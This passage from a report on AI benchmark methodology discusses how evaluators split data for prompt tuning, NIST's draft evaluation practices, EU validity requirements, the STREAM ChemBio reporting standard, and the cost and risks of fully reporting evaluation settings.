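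The network suggests using two to five benchmark questions to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80 percent of the benchmark for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. Fang and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for annotating texts: explore, select, then evaluate.

These percentages would work badly on MMMU's validation split, because a final score on only 180 to 270 questions would be very uncertain. An evaluator would do better to tune on all 900 questions and report on the test split. The guide allows for this in a footnote, which says that the number of questions in each part matters more than the percentages.

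For comparisons between models, the network advises evaluators always to mark every model's answers in the same way. It says that whether to give the models the same prompt depends on the purpose, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model can do. The guide also recommends recording which settings evaluators tried, which they rejected and why. It recommends standard errors or confidence intervals, but doesn't mention adjusting them for the number of prompts tried.

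The guide builds on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices from NIST. Its three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March.

NIST has also started testing models itself, on data that developers never see. In July, it announced the first three tasks, which are for vision-language models and cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to publish the dataset, task, model, metric, score and uncertainty for each result, but the plan doesn't mention prompts (NIST, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the agency warned against assuming that early scores predict performance in all real applications.

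NIST has drafted a separate method for organisations that want to test models on their own work. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage way to build customised tests, including tests of multimodal models.

An appendix to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to a summary by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Internal validity means the result reflects what the evaluator meant to measure and not a flaw in the test. External validity means the result also holds outside the test. A score would lack internal validity if the parser missed correct answers, and it would be hard to reproduce if the prompt were secret.

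*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report scores one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard, partly to learn which recommendations are hard to follow.

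One could apply the same scheme to the thirteen items in the reporting list. The poor report on Model X would earn at most one point, for the word "zero-shot", which rules out solved examples. One weakness is that every item counts equally, so a developer could lose as much for omitting the temperature as for omitting the tools.

### Is full reporting worth the cost?

Much of the list requires almost no extra work. The prompts and the parser already exist as files, and evaluation software can log the settings. An evaluator who chose among ten prompts already has ten scores, so publishing their spread takes one more line.

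An evaluator who used a single prompt would have to run more prompts. Running nine more on MMMU's validation split would require 8,100 more answers, fewer than one run of the test split. At GPT-5.6 Luna's price per call in the chess study, those answers would cost about $16. Images and longer reasoning would raise the cost, perhaps by a lot at maximum effort. Tuning rival models as thoroughly or searching the training data for copied images takes far more work.

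Some details are also risky to publish. The prompt that best draws out a dangerous skill could help someone misuse the model, and publishing questions from a hidden test set would ruin the set. An evaluator can instead give the prompts to a trusted outside reviewer and publish only the number of prompts and how the scores varied. Developers may also want to keep their training data secret, but they can still search it for test questions and report what they find.

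Length is another drawback. Anthropic's September card runs to more than 200 pages, and few readers will search it for one setting. A short table of the settings beside each score would help more than another appendix.

The network's guide does not specify which steps evaluators with little money should prioritize, but the sizes of the effects suggest an order. Tools changed one score by 44 points and a parser changed another by 46, while choosing among ten similar prompts inflates a score by about one point. An evaluator with room for only a few lines should therefore describe the tools, parser, prompt, reasoning mode and data split. The number of prompts tried matters when a claim depends on a lead of a point or two, as many claims to first place on a leaderboard do.
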